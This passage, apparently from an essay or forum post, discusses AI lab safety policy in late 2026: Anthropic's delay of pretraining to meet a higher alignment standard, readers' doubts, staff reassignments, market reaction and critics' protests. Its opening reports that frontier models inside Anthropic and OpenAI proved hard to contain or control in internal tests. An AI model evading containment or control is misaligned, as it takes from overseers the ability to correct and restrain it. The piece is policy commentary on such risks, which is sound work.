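Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not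 make it safe. This is correct, and it is a reason not to treat a narrow release as a substitute for a pause.

### The delay of November 2026

The clearest case of a developer stopping because it had not met a safety standard came from Anthropic, after it had withdrawn its promise to stop in such cases. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security could keep up.

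Some readers of StanislavKrym's post were suspicious. One of them, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the company was using the announcement as cover, somebody would probably blow the whistle. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also check. The company also reassigned staff, which is more disruptive than changing a date. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following from the teams that build the models.

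Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, since it covers one morning's trading and investors may have been reacting to something else, but it doesn't support the idea that a company can't afford to wait a few weeks. Investors might react differently to a delay long enough to lose the lead, and the argument for version 3.0 was about such delays.

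The announcement did not win over Anthropic's critics. Earlier in the month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. A voluntary delay does not answer their complaint, because the company can end it whenever it likes. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January, so the company that set the higher standard will also decide whether it has met that standard.
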